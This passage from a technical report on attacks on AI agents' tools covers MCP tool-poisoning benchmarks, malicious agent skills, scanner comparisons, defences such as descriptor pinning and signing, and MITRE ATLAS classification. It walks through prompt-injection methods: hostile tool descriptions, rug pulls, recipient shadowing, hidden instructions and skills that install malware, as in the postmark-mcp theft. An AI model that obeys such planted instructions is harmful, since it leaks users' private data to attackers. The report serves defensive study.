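| Qwen3 8B without reasoning | 14.0% | 0.0% |

The likely reason is timing. A tool's result is the newest text in the context when the model has to choose its next action, so a bare command can work. A description appears among many others, before the user has asked for anything. The successful descriptions specified when their instruction applied and included a reason for it, while InjecAgent's commands had no such condition.

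This comparison means that a model's score on one kind of attack is poor evidence about the other, though it covers only one fairly small model. It doesn't show whether tool results or descriptions are more dangerous, because the team did not also test its own instructions in results.

*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks in which the agent could take up to 20 steps. Its 245 cases covered web browsing, financial analysis, navigation, code repositories and web search. The 13 models tested included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The attack success rate ranged from 29.8% for Qwen3 235B to 48.2% for o4-mini, and was 37.6% for GPT-5.

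Those totals also include attacks that don't use hostile descriptions. The benchmark has 20 attack types, and about a quarter of its cases tamper with the client's side of the system or the user's input instead of the server. Among the description attacks, those that redirected the agent to a different tool succeeded 70.6% of the time, while the other forms of description poisoning averaged 19.1%. No agent completed more than 21.2% of its tasks under attack.

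*When the Manual Lies*, from May 2026, reports much higher rates. Liu, Tang and colleagues built 32 cases and ran each five times on eight models in a sandbox. They inspected files and server logs to check whether the harm had happened. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The agents still completed at least 91.8% of the users' requests on average, so most victims would have seen nothing unusual in the outcome.

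Attacks that altered a familiar tool succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% for attacks that introduced a new one. Liu's team suggests that agents trust familiar tools more. The difference could also come from the wording, since the altered tools' descriptions presented the harmful step as routine maintenance. The decimals in these rates are unreliable. The paper gives several models a rate of 99.8% on altered tools, but with 160 runs per model, the highest possible rate below 100% is 99.4%.

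The same model can look fairly resistant in one benchmark and almost defenceless in another:

| Model | *MCPTox* | *MCP-SafetyBench*, all attack types | *When the Manual Lies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | not tested | 42.0% | 99.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | 33.1% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | not tested | 90.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 58.5% with reasoning, 23.7% without | not tested | 72.3% |

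*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) also reports a 25.1% success rate for tool poisoning against GPT-4o. The rate in each of these tests depends on the combination of model, attacks and client, so Pellow can't use one to predict how often its own assistant would fail.

The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.5, in 12 frameworks (libraries for building agents). The tests, run in July 2026, gave every model the same instructions and tool definitions. Attacks succeeded in 4.6% of valid runs with the framework AG2, 16.6% with Pydantic AI and 24.1% with LlamaIndex. A company could therefore change its exposure by switching frameworks without changing models, though a particular attack may still succeed in a framework with a low average.

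### Are more capable models easier to steer?

*MCPTox* and *When the Manual Lies* both conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. This is plausible because a hostile description is an instruction, sometimes with several steps, and a model that follows instructions well is more likely to notice it and carry it out. A weak model may fail to complete the attack for the same reason it fails at ordinary work.

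The evidence in *MCPTox* is less tidy. These are its results for four sizes of Qwen3:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the attack success rate at every model size, by 22 to 35 percentage points. Model size had no consistent effect. The 14-billion-parameter model was safer than the 8-billion, and the largest was safer than the 32-billion. Across developers, the small Phi-4 was about twice as vulnerable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

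The effect of reasoning did not appear in *MCP-SafetyBench*, where models with and without it had similar success rates. Zong and colleagues found that models which completed more tasks also resisted fewer attacks, with a correlation of −0.57. That correlation is moderate, comes from only 13 models, and accounts for about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Task success under attack is also an odd measure of capability, since it places GPT-5 below o4-mini and level with Grok 4.

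*When the Manual Lies* says that the five most capable models executed the attack in over 89% of cases, but it gives no independent ranking of capability. Those five are the models with the highest attack rates. GPT-4o, the most vulnerable, is older than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which executed the attack less often.

A low score can also mean that the attack did not suit the model. Only 14.9% of the attacks in *MCPTox* succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. *MCP-ITP* (2026), which uses software to improve poisoned descriptions over several rounds, reached 84.2% on the same model and 47.6% on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Within the Qwen3 family, though, *MCP-ITP* found that more capable models were more vulnerable.

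*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a study of tools that web pages offer to agents, provides the best comparison between model generations. Averaged over the five attack conditions that relied on the wording of a description, GPT-4o called the malicious tool in 53% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 37%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 26% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. There were exceptions, including one condition in which Claude's rate rose from 30% to 50%. Attacks that exploited weaknesses in the protocol itself succeeded almost every time against every generation tested.

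A model probably becomes easier to attack once it is able enough to understand and carry out the planted instruction. Beyond that point, differences in training seem to matter more than general capability. Pellow therefore has no reason, based on these results, to choose an old model for safety, though the protocol attacks show that using a new one is not enough protection.

### Agent skills

A skill is a package of instructions and other material that an agent uses to do a particular job. It is usually a folder of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files. Pellow might install one for turning customer complaints into repair orders. The agent's software typically shows the model a short summary of each skill, and the model opens the full instructions when a task seems to match.

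In February 2026, researchers found malicious skills on ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent. The risk resembles that of a hostile tool description. An order to read a private file looks out of place in a tool description, which should explain what the tool does, but skills are supposed to contain instructions. A filter that rejected every text with instructions for the model would therefore reject every useful skill too.

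A skill can also combine hostile text with hostile code. Suppose the repair-order skill requires a "helper program" before first use. If the agent can run commands, it may download and start the program. If it can't, it may ask an engineer to do so, and the engineer has less reason to be suspicious of a request from Pellow's own assistant. In either case, the instructions can look harmless because the malicious code is in the download.

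Reviewing a skill therefore means reading its instructions, inspecting its scripts and following every link it fetches from. The attacker can replace a linked file later without changing the skill. If Pellow discovers such an attack, deleting the skill's folder keeps the instructions out of future conversations, but the helper program stays on the machine and the attacker keeps any access it provided.

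## How can an agent's tools be checked and contained?

When an engineer at Pellow reads a tool's description and approves it, the approval covers only the text shown that day. A remote server can send different text later, and the code behind an accurate description can still steal data. Some controls therefore check the tool before and after approval. Others limit what a hostile tool can reach when a check fails.

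### Pinning the descriptor

A client can use a hash to detect changes to a tool's description. When a tool is approved, the client hashes the whole descriptor and stores the result. It recomputes the hash each time it fetches the tool list again, and passes the descriptor to the model only if the hashes match. Otherwise, it withholds the tool and asks an engineer to approve the new text.

Here is how that works for the heating-cost calculator. The hashes are invented and shortened (a common type has 64 characters):

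| Event | Description from the server | Hash | Client's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer approves the tool | "Estimates yearly heating costs. Needs the customer's postcode." | 7c1e | Stores the hash |
| The developer alters one sentence | "Estimates yearly heating costs. Needs the customer's postcode and phone number." | e05a | Withholds the tool and asks again |
| The developer changes only the code, which now passes postcodes to an advertiser | The approved text | 7c1e | Allows the tool |

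The altered sentence contains no suspicious command, so a scanner would probably pass it, but the client can detect the alteration because any change to the descriptor's text changes its hash. The client hashes only the descriptor, so it does not detect the change to the code.

If Pellow runs the server from a package on its own machine, it can also pin the package version and hash the files. This would have kept the malicious version of postmark-mcp off a machine until someone approved the update. With a remote server, Pellow has no code to hash.

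The hash has to cover every field of the tool's descriptor, because an instruction can be in the description of a single argument. The client should put the fields in a fixed order before hashing them, or a harmless reordering will trigger an alarm. It should also treat a new tool as unapproved, since a tool's description can affect an agent that never calls it. The tool's icon can still change without changing the hash, because the descriptor contains only the icon's web address.

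Pinning also interrupts people for harmless edits, because any change to the text, even a corrected comma, produces a new hash. Engineers who see many harmless edits may stop reading them and miss a planted instruction. Showing only what changed would make each review shorter.

The Model Context Protocol does not force clients to ask for new approval when a tool's definition changes, according to an experiment in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026). The result was the same with three independently written server libraries. The experiment used a reference client, so some products may still choose to ask again.

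### Signed definitions

A hash shows that a descriptor has changed, but not who changed it. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that publishers sign tool definitions and that clients check the signature before accepting a tool. If an attacker took over the calculator's server without getting the publisher's key, a description the attacker changed would fail the check. Another proposal, ETDI, combines enhanced tool definitions with access rules to stop rug pulls and tools that impersonate other tools.

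As with model files, a valid signature does not make the content safe. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version with his own key. Rashidi adds that a properly registered tool can still have a description containing an instruction hidden from the person who approves the tool. Signing is most useful together with pinning, because Pellow can use the hash to detect a change and the signature to check whether the expected publisher made it.

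### Showing people what the model reads

A person can approve only what the client displays, and the protocol doesn't require the display to match what the model receives. Rashidi tested eight ways of planting instructions in a server's messages. All eight reached the model, and one was invisible on the approval screen. The client can fix this by showing the exact text it will give the model and marking or rejecting anything it can't display.

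Users also need to be able to read a call's arguments in full before approving it. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline, a coding agent, included every argument in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. A user could easily miss stolen credentials at the end of a long argument.

### Review by the registry

A registry can examine a tool once on behalf of everyone who might install it, if it has enough reviewers. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that the number of skills on ClawHub rose from 33,399 to 65,175 in 91 days, or by about 350 a day. If each review took 15 minutes, checking the new skills would occupy 11 people for eight hours every day, not counting updates to existing skills.

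User feedback is too sparse to make up for missing checks, since about 78% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills the researchers could read, 85% contained signs of sensitive abilities, such as running commands or using the network. Those signs came from matching text patterns and don't mean that a skill is dangerous, but they suggest how many skills deserve a careful look.

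### Scanners for descriptions and skills

Registries rely on automatic scanners. Some use rules to look for patterns such as the path to a private key or a command that downloads and runs a script. Others ask a language model whether a tool's instructions fit its stated purpose. A model can recognise a harmful request in unfamiliar wording, but it has to read text that the attacker wrote, so a planted instruction could mislead the scanner as well as the agent.

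Rashidi tried a simple check for suspicious strings in tool descriptions. It missed four of the eight attack techniques and flagged none of 25 harmless descriptions. The samples are too small to give reliable rates, and the techniques were written for the experiment.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, ran a larger test on 140 skills. They compared existing scanners with their own system, which combines rules, a trial run in a sandbox and a language model's judgement:

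| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor, Microsoft's rules for suspicious code | 26 | 17 |
| YARA, with general malware rules | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with rules and code analysis | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model, Qwen3 8B | 68 | 40 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' system | 68 | 5 |

YARA flagged 91% of the malicious skills but also 82% of the harmless ones. Harmless skills triggered an average of 106 alerts, compared with 60 for malicious ones. Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner made it worse both at detecting malicious skills and at avoiding false alarms, though a larger model might have done better.

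In the sandbox, an agent tried out each skill for up to five minutes with dummy data. It skipped dangerous steps but recorded what the skill had asked for. To see how much this helped, Truong-Le and colleagues gave the language model different evidence about the same skills:

| Evidence given to the model | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's own files | 54 | 21 |
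| The files and the rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| The files and the sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All of these | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record made the biggest difference. With rule matches alone, the model was too cautious about calling anything malicious. A skill that stays harmless until a certain date could still go undetected in a five-minute sandbox run.

The comparison with Cisco's scanner is less informative, because the new system used a model with 122 billion parameters for its final judgement. Two-thirds of the skills labelled harmless in the full collection came from a list that nobody had independently checked, so some "false alarms" may have been correct. The team also prevented only exact copies from appearing in both the development and test data, so near-copies of a malicious skill could have been in both, which would make the test easier.

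More than half of the test skills were malicious, which is not typical of a registry. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, the new system would raise 85 correct alarms and 825 false ones at these rates. Cisco's scanner without the language model would raise 91 correct alarms and 5,445 false ones. A registry could use the new system to choose which skills people should review, but using either system to remove skills automatically would delete many good ones.

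Scanners also disagree with each other. For 61,990 skills, Xiong and Zhang compared the results of the three scanners that ClawHub uses. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. *Context Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern on another marketplace, Skills.sh, where at least one of five scanners flagged 19% of skills, but all five flagged just 33 of 27,111.

Disagreement doesn't reveal which scanner is right. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares scanners with the registry's own verdict, but that verdict can be wrong too. Xiong and Zhang therefore had two people label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output, then weighted the results to represent a pool of 276:

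| Scanner on ClawHub | Flagged, of skills that people thought needed review | Left alone, of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 81% |
| Analysis of the files by rules | 22% | 95% |
| VirusTotal, which combines many malware scanners | 25% | 85% |

Human reviewers also thought that 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged needed a review. They flagged any definite concern about matters such as privacy or money, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of those skills were malicious. But it does mean that Pellow can't rely on a clean ClawHub badge instead of reading a skill.

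### Permissions for each tool

Containing a tool means limiting its access to what it needs. A calculator, for example, needs a few numbers but no access to files, e-mail or the network. Huang and colleagues recommend access tokens with narrow scopes, isolated containers, restricted file access and a list of permitted network destinations, but they did not test how well these measures work or how many legitimate tasks they prevent.

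The MCP specification allows servers to list only the tools that a client's credentials permit. If Pellow gave its assistant a credential for sending order confirmations, an honest e-mail server could leave out its tools for reading and deleting mail. The model would then read fewer tool descriptions and be able to take fewer actions.

Permissions for a whole tool are still too broad to stop shadowing, because the assistant is allowed to send e-mail and the attacker only changes the recipient. Pellow's client can prevent this by allowing a confirmation e-mail only if the recipient matches the address on the order. Ordinary program code makes this check, so a tool description cannot override it.

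The same check would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which added its extra recipient after the client had made a correct call. If the copy went out through Postmark along with the original, a network rule that let the package contact only Postmark would not have helped either. Pellow would need a limit on recipients at the mail service, where the package's code could not bypass it.

### Separate contexts for separate servers

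A tool's description can influence only a model that reads it, so Pellow can give the calculator to a second model in a separate conversation. That model receives the calculator's description and the details of the customer's heating, and the software passes only its numerical answer to the main assistant. A hostile description could still cause a wrong estimate, but its instructions would never reach the main assistant, which sends e-mail.

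The separation works because the second model returns only a number, which can't carry an instruction. If it could return a paragraph, it could pass the instruction along. Many tools need to return text, though, and a task that combines several tools would need more model calls and more code to connect them.

Model Context Protocol points out that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on all the tools in a session. A tool that searches e-mail may be harmless alone but dangerous when combined with one that can send messages to strangers.

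### Confirming consequential actions

Some actions, such as refunds above a certain amount, are rare and serious enough for a person to approve each one. The client should build the approval dialog from the actual tool call, because a model that has followed a planted instruction may describe the call misleadingly. The approver usually shouldn't be the customer, who can't judge whether Pellow should make the refund.

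Confirmation prompts become less effective the more often people see them. Huang and colleagues describe users who approve requests out of habit, and Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes. Only about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode, which blocks all changes. Some of the others may not know about it, but many presumably need an agent that can make changes.

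Telling the model to be careful does not replace these controls. It can also make an agent useless, as the strongest defensive instruction did in Fogel and colleagues' chat-template experiments.

### Rules on where data may go

An agent can leak data if it has access to private information, reads text from outsiders and can send something out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. A client can keep track of the first two conditions and restrict outgoing calls once both hold:

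| Step in the conversation | Private data read | Outside text read | May the agent send e-mail freely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant starts with Pellow's instructions | no | no | yes |
| It looks up an order | yes | no | yes |
| It retrieves a forum post | yes | yes | no, a member of staff must approve |

Applied strictly, this rule would make Pellow's assistant almost useless for its main job. Every customer message is text from an outsider, and almost every confirmation contains private data, so staff would have to approve nearly every e-mail.

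A more precise rule tracks individual values instead of the whole conversation. The recipient's address must come from the order record, and the order details in the message must belong to that customer. The assistant can then send a confirmation after reading any number of forum posts, because a post can't supply the recipient's address. The drawback is that Pellow's customers could no longer ask the assistant to send a copy to a relative.

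The rules have to cover every way data can leave, including image addresses like the one in the EchoLeak attack. Any labels the rules rely on to describe tools have to come from someone Pellow trusts. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features, some of which would let a tool declare that it handles sensitive data or returns untrusted text. These labels would save Pellow work when the server is honest, but a hostile server could leave them out.

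### What the MCP specification requires

The specification distinguishes what developers must do from what they should do. Model Context Protocol's July 2026 page on tools puts most of the protection for users in the second group:

| | Clients | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Must | Treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs |
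| Should | Ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the inputs before a call, check results before the model gets them, and log tool use | Notify subscribed clients when the list of tools changes |

The page does not require new approval when a tool's description changes. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the July revision's changes, includes time limits for stored tool lists but no signing or pinning of descriptors.

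The specification is harder to interpret on consent. Its general principles require the program running the agent to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, and the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), had the same wording. The page on tools states only that a person should be able to refuse a call. A developer could read the principle as requiring one approval at installation or a new one for every call. Model Context Protocol also states that the protocol itself "cannot enforce these security principles".

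Under the rule on annotations, each client decides which servers to trust. During the original discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a hint known to be unreliable. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint. In practice, most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it, according to Model Context Protocol.

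Pellow could use a simpler policy and believe an annotation from an unknown source only when it makes the client more careful. Falsely labeling a tool as destructive leads to one unnecessary confirmation, but the loss of a customer database could result if a destructive tool is labeled read-only.

### How real clients behaved

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues connected seven clients to a malicious server and tried four attacks. They called a result safe if the client or its model prevented the attack, partial if some protection or warning remained, and unsafe if the attack succeeded:

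| Client | Reading private files | Logging the user's activity | Disguised link | Running a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | safe | partial | safe | safe |
| Cline | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Continue | safe | safe | partial | safe |
| Gemini CLI | partial | safe | safe | safe |
| Claude Code | partial | safe | safe | safe |
| Langflow | partial | partial | safe | partial |
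| Cursor | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

None of the seven clients prevented all four attacks. Five accepted tool descriptions without checking them, and the other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, checked them only partly.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their test can't separate the two effects because the clients ran different models. Cursor used its default selection of models, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the others used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also attribute several safe results to the model's refusal. They attribute Cline's refusal to read private files to the client's pattern detection in one place and to the model in another.

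Some results are also weak evidence about security design. Gemini CLI and Claude Code were safe from the disguised link because, according to the researchers, a terminal could not display one. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when the user explicitly told them to, which differs from a tool description triggering the script without the user's knowledge. The tested versions are now about a year old, and the team did not test sandboxing. The safest use of the table is as a list of attacks to try on whichever client Pellow is considering.

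### Protocol, client or registry?

Rashidi mainly blames the protocol, because the same attacks worked with every server library and the standard did not require an accurate approval screen or a second approval. MCP's maintainers answer that annotations can only inform decisions, and that guarantees should come from access control, network limits and sandboxes. Huang and colleagues want clients to validate descriptions and limit what tools can do, but also ask standards bodies for stricter guidance and a certification programme.

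The maintainers are right that a sentence in a specification can't stop a hostile server, but client developers could follow it and certifiers could test for compliance. The July revision already requires clients that connect over HTTP to exclude a tool if certain header settings in its descriptor are malformed. Requiring clients to withhold a tool whose description has changed since approval would be similar, although it would interrupt users more often.

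Registries can remove a malicious package before most people install it, which no client can do. But a registry's review doesn't cover what a remote server sends afterward, or which other tools a user has connected. Xiong and Zhang argue that registry records, reviews of a skill's content and limits imposed by the user's own software serve different purposes, so a single trust score should not replace them.

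The client is the only one of the three that receives every tool description, can identify which tools share a conversation and can block a call before it happens. Most checking and containment therefore has to happen in the client, whatever the standard eventually requires. Until clients do this by default, companies like Pellow have to add the checks themselves or connect fewer tools.

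## How does MITRE ATLAS classify these attacks?

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a public catalogue of attacks on AI, started in 2020 by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It gives each kind of attack a name and a number, so that Pellow, its suppliers and an outside investigator can be sure they are discussing the same one. Its design follows ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks on computer systems.

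The data file for release 2026.07, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), is made up of these parts:

- A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one point in an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Fourteen of the 16 tactics correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI.
- A technique is a way of achieving a tactic. It has a number such as AML.T0010, and a more specific sub-technique adds three digits, as in AML.T0010.003.
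- A mitigation is a control, with links to the techniques it should help against. There are 37.
- A case study breaks a real incident or a researchers' exercise into steps. Each step has a technique, the tactic it served and the steps it led to.
- A maturity label shows how far a technique has got outside theory. Roughly, Feasible means that research suggests it works, Demonstrated that someone has shown it on a realistic system, and Realized that an attacker has used it.

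One technique can serve several tactics. In one case study, researchers sent an e-mail with hidden instructions to an inbox connected to ChatGPT. The instructions made ChatGPT use its tools to read the victim's mail. MITRE classes this step as the technique AI Agent Tool Invocation and assigns it to the tactic Privilege Escalation because the researchers could not have read the mail themselves. ChatGPT then used its tools to pass the instructions on to the victim's contacts, which MITRE classes as the same technique under the tactic Lateral Movement.

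### The entries for these attacks

| Attack | Technique | Maturity | Mitigations linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise in general | AML.T0010 | Realized | Checksums, guardrails, bill of materials, red-team tests |
| – through hardware | AML.T0010.000 | Feasible | None |
| – through AI software | AML.T0010.001 | Realized | Using several different models, code signing, red-team tests |
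| – through data | AML.T0010.002 | Realized | Access control, cleaning the data, checksums, dataset provenance, red-team tests |
| – through a model | AML.T0010.003 | Realized | Access control, using several different models, testing the model, code signing, keeping models off users' devices, red-team tests |
| – through a container registry | AML.T0010.004 | Demonstrated | None |
| – through an agent's tool | AML.T0010.005 | Realized | Red-team tests |
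| Unsafe AI artifacts | AML.T0011.000 | Realized | Restricting library loading, code signing, checksums, scanning, user training, bill of materials |
| Malware embedded in a model | AML.T0018.002 | Realized | Code signing |
| Altered prompt construction, such as a chat template | AML.T0018.003 | Demonstrated | None |
| Training-data poisoning | AML.T0020 | Realized | Limiting what the developer publishes, access control, cleaning the data, testing the model, bill of materials, dataset provenance, red-team tests |
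| RAG poisoning | AML.T0070 | Demonstrated | Guardrails, red-team tests |
| Tool data poisoning | AML.T0099 | Feasible | Guardrails |
| Tool poisoning in general | AML.T0110 | Realized | None |
| – in the definition | AML.T0110.000 | Demonstrated | None |
| – in the implementation | AML.T0110.001 | Realized | None |
| – in the runtime response | AML.T0110.002 | Feasible | None |

Guardrails are filters and checks on what a model reads, writes and does. In red-team tests, people attack their own organisation's system with permission.

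"None" means only that MITRE has not linked a mitigation to the technique. MITRE links no mitigations to tool poisoning, but it links 12 to AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), which often follows from a malicious tool description. These include permission limits, human approval and logging, and some of them could stop a malicious calculator tool from redirecting Pellow's e-mail.

MITRE links code signing to the parent technique, Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018), and to its three older sub-techniques, but not to the prompt construction sub-technique, which covers chat templates. The link is probably missing because MITRE only added that sub-technique on 31 July 2026. Signing the complete model would help protect chat templates too.

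MITRE gives a short reason for linking each mitigation to an attack but no test results, so a long list of mitigations doesn't mean that an attack is easy to stop. Some of the reasons are also overstated. For example, MITRE states that checking signatures ensures that unsafe artifacts "will not be introduced to the system", but a model that was malicious when its publisher signed it would pass. MITRE also recommends guardrails against supply-chain compromise because they can detect harmful code in a model's output. That would not help against a malicious pickle file, whose code runs before the model produces any output.

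### The way in and the effect

MITRE ATLAS places AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) under the Initial Access tactic. Its sub-techniques identify the kind of component that gave the attacker access, but not what the attacker did next. A malicious pickle file and a safetensors file with a backdoor in its weights both fall under AML.T0010.003, the sub-technique for models. To describe the effect, an analyst would add Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002) for the pickle and Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) for the backdoor. The Australian Signals Directorate mapped its guidance to AML.T0010 alone, so the mapping doesn't cover the effects of these attacks.

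The same effect can occur without a supply-chain compromise. If a vendor's contractor poisons Pellow's support conversations before delivery, both AML.T0010.002 and AML.T0020 apply. If an intruder edits them on Pellow's own server, AML.T0020 applies, along with whatever technique let the intruder in, but AML.T0010.002 does not.

The postmark-mcp theft shows how the numbers combine. MITRE cites it in its entries on agent tools and poisoned implementations. The sequence below applies MITRE's definitions to the case, but it is an interpretation and not MITRE's own case study:

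| What happened | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The developer copied Postmark's official project and used its name on npm | Masquerading (AML.T0074) | Defense Evasion |
| After 15 clean versions had won users, he prepared a malicious one | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109) | Defense Evasion |
| He published version 1.0.16 | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: AI Agent Tools (AML.T0115.002) | Resource Development |
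| A company installed it | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Agent Tool (AML.T0010.005) | Initial Access |
| The altered code stayed on the company's machine | AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Implementation (AML.T0110.001) | Persistence |
| The company's agent called the tool to send an e-mail | User Execution: Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0011.002) | Execution |
| The code sent a blind copy to the developer | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Exfiltration |

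One added line of code produced an attack with seven techniques. Another analyst might choose Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) for the last step, because ordinary code did the copying.

Breaking the attack into steps shows where a defender could have interrupted it. MITRE links scanning by the registry to the tool's publication, red-team tests to its installation, and limits on tool permissions to the theft. Defenders can also rehearse such an attack. MITRE (2026) reported in May that it had developed playbook structures for emulating attacks on AI systems, starting with scenarios such as prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

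### The July 2026 revision

MITRE introduced tool poisoning as a technique in March 2026 and divided it into three sub-techniques on 31 July:

- Definition and Instructions covers anything static that explains a tool to the model, including descriptions, parameter names, annotations and a skill's instruction files. It also covers shadowing.
- Implementation covers hostile code inside the tool, as in postmark-mcp.
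- Runtime Response covers a malicious or compromised tool that deliberately returns content meant to influence what the model does next.

The revision also separates tool poisoning from bad data that an honest tool fetches. Suppose Pellow's assistant reads an instruction to forward customer records:

| Where the instruction came from | Technique |
|---|---|
| An attacker put it in a document in Pellow's files, and an honest search tool returned it | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) |
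| The search tool's operator made the tool add it to a genuine document | Tool poisoning: Runtime Response (AML.T0110.002) |
| An honest browsing tool fetched it from the attacker's own website | Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) |

The model may receive the same words in all three cases. The technique depends on who added them and who controls their source. Those two facts also determine whether Pellow has to clean up its files, remove the tool or block the website. An investigator could not distinguish the first two rows from a log of the tool's output alone, and would have to compare the output with the stored document.

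MITRE also distinguishes tool poisoning from ordinary malware. If an attacker uses a tool's package only to deliver malware, without changing what the tool appears to do, MITRE suggests classifying it as a malicious package. This distinction is hard to apply to skills. For example, a skill for repair orders that tells the agent to install a malicious "helper program" gives the model a hostile instruction and delivers ordinary malware, so it fits both descriptions.

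The same revision covers chat templates more clearly through a new technique, Modify Prompt Construction Logic, which also includes tokenizer settings and embedded system instructions. MITRE also rewrote Unsafe AI Artifacts to state that an attacker need not exploit a software vulnerability. Under this wording, an altered template can be an attack even if Hugging Face was right to tell Fogel's team that the template exposed no vulnerability in the company's system.

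Revisions like this make older reports harder to compare with newer ones. MITRE's *Updates* (October 2025) records that AI Agent Tool Invocation used to be called LLM Plugin Compromise. Older documents use AML.T0019 for publishing poisoned datasets and AML.T0058 for publishing poisoned models, but the July release has neither number and covers both techniques under AML.T0115. Anyone who cites a technique should therefore give the release as well as the number.

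### Where the entries overlap

A false post on Pellow's customer forum can fit one or two ATLAS techniques, depending on how the assistant retrieves it. RAG poisoning covers malicious content in data that a RAG system indexes. Tool data poisoning covers malicious content in any source that an agent reaches through a tool, and MITRE's examples include knowledge bases and search indexes. If Pellow's software searches the indexed data before every answer, the post is RAG poisoning. If the engineers make that search a tool that the assistant calls when needed, the post is also tool data poisoning.

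ATLAS also divides an attack on a retrieval store into stages. The attacker finds out what the system indexes (Gather RAG-Indexed Targets, AML.T0064), writes text that will rank well (Retrieval Content Crafting, AML.T0066), and gets that text into the store (RAG Poisoning). A fourth technique, False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071), uses text inside an ordinary document to imitate a separate search result, so that the model treats part of one document as another.

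A single malicious pickle can collect even more labels:

- AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003), for the way in
- Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002), for adding the code to the file
- Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000), for the victim's act of loading it
- Machine Compromise: AI Artifacts (AML.T0112.001), if the attacker takes over the computer.

These labels describe different parts of the attack, so using all four is reasonable. But anyone who counted techniques across incident reports would count this attack four times.

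The boundary between poisoned data and a poisoned model is less clear. Training Data Poisoning covers tampering with the training examples, while Poison AI Model covers changing the model's weights, which MITRE says can include training on poisoned data. Training a backdoored model and publishing it fits Poison AI Model better. Tampering with the conversations Pellow purchased fits Training Data Poisoning, but once Pellow has trained on them, its model is also poisoned, so analysts could reasonably label this incident either way.

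### Why maturity is not frequency

ATLAS labels a technique Realized if attackers are known to have used it at least once, so Pellow can't use the label to judge which attack to expect most often. Embed Malware and Training Data Poisoning are both Realized, but one may be more common than the other.

The label also gives little information about which version of an attack has occurred. MITRE's case studies of real incidents include two with "poisoning" in their titles. In one, from 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abusive messages by sending it similar ones. In the other, someone flooded VirusTotal with altered samples of one ransomware family. Neither resembles planting 250 documents in a language model's training corpus. The broad technique could carry the highest label even if that kind of attack had only been carried out in laboratories.

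A technique's label can also depend on which attacks MITRE files under it. The e-mail to ChatGPT seems to fit tool data poisoning, because it reached the model through a connected mailbox. MITRE filed it under Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) instead, and tool data poisoning is still only Feasible. Similarly, Embed Malware is Realized, but taking over a machine with a malicious AI artifact is Feasible, even though the same pickle file could do both.

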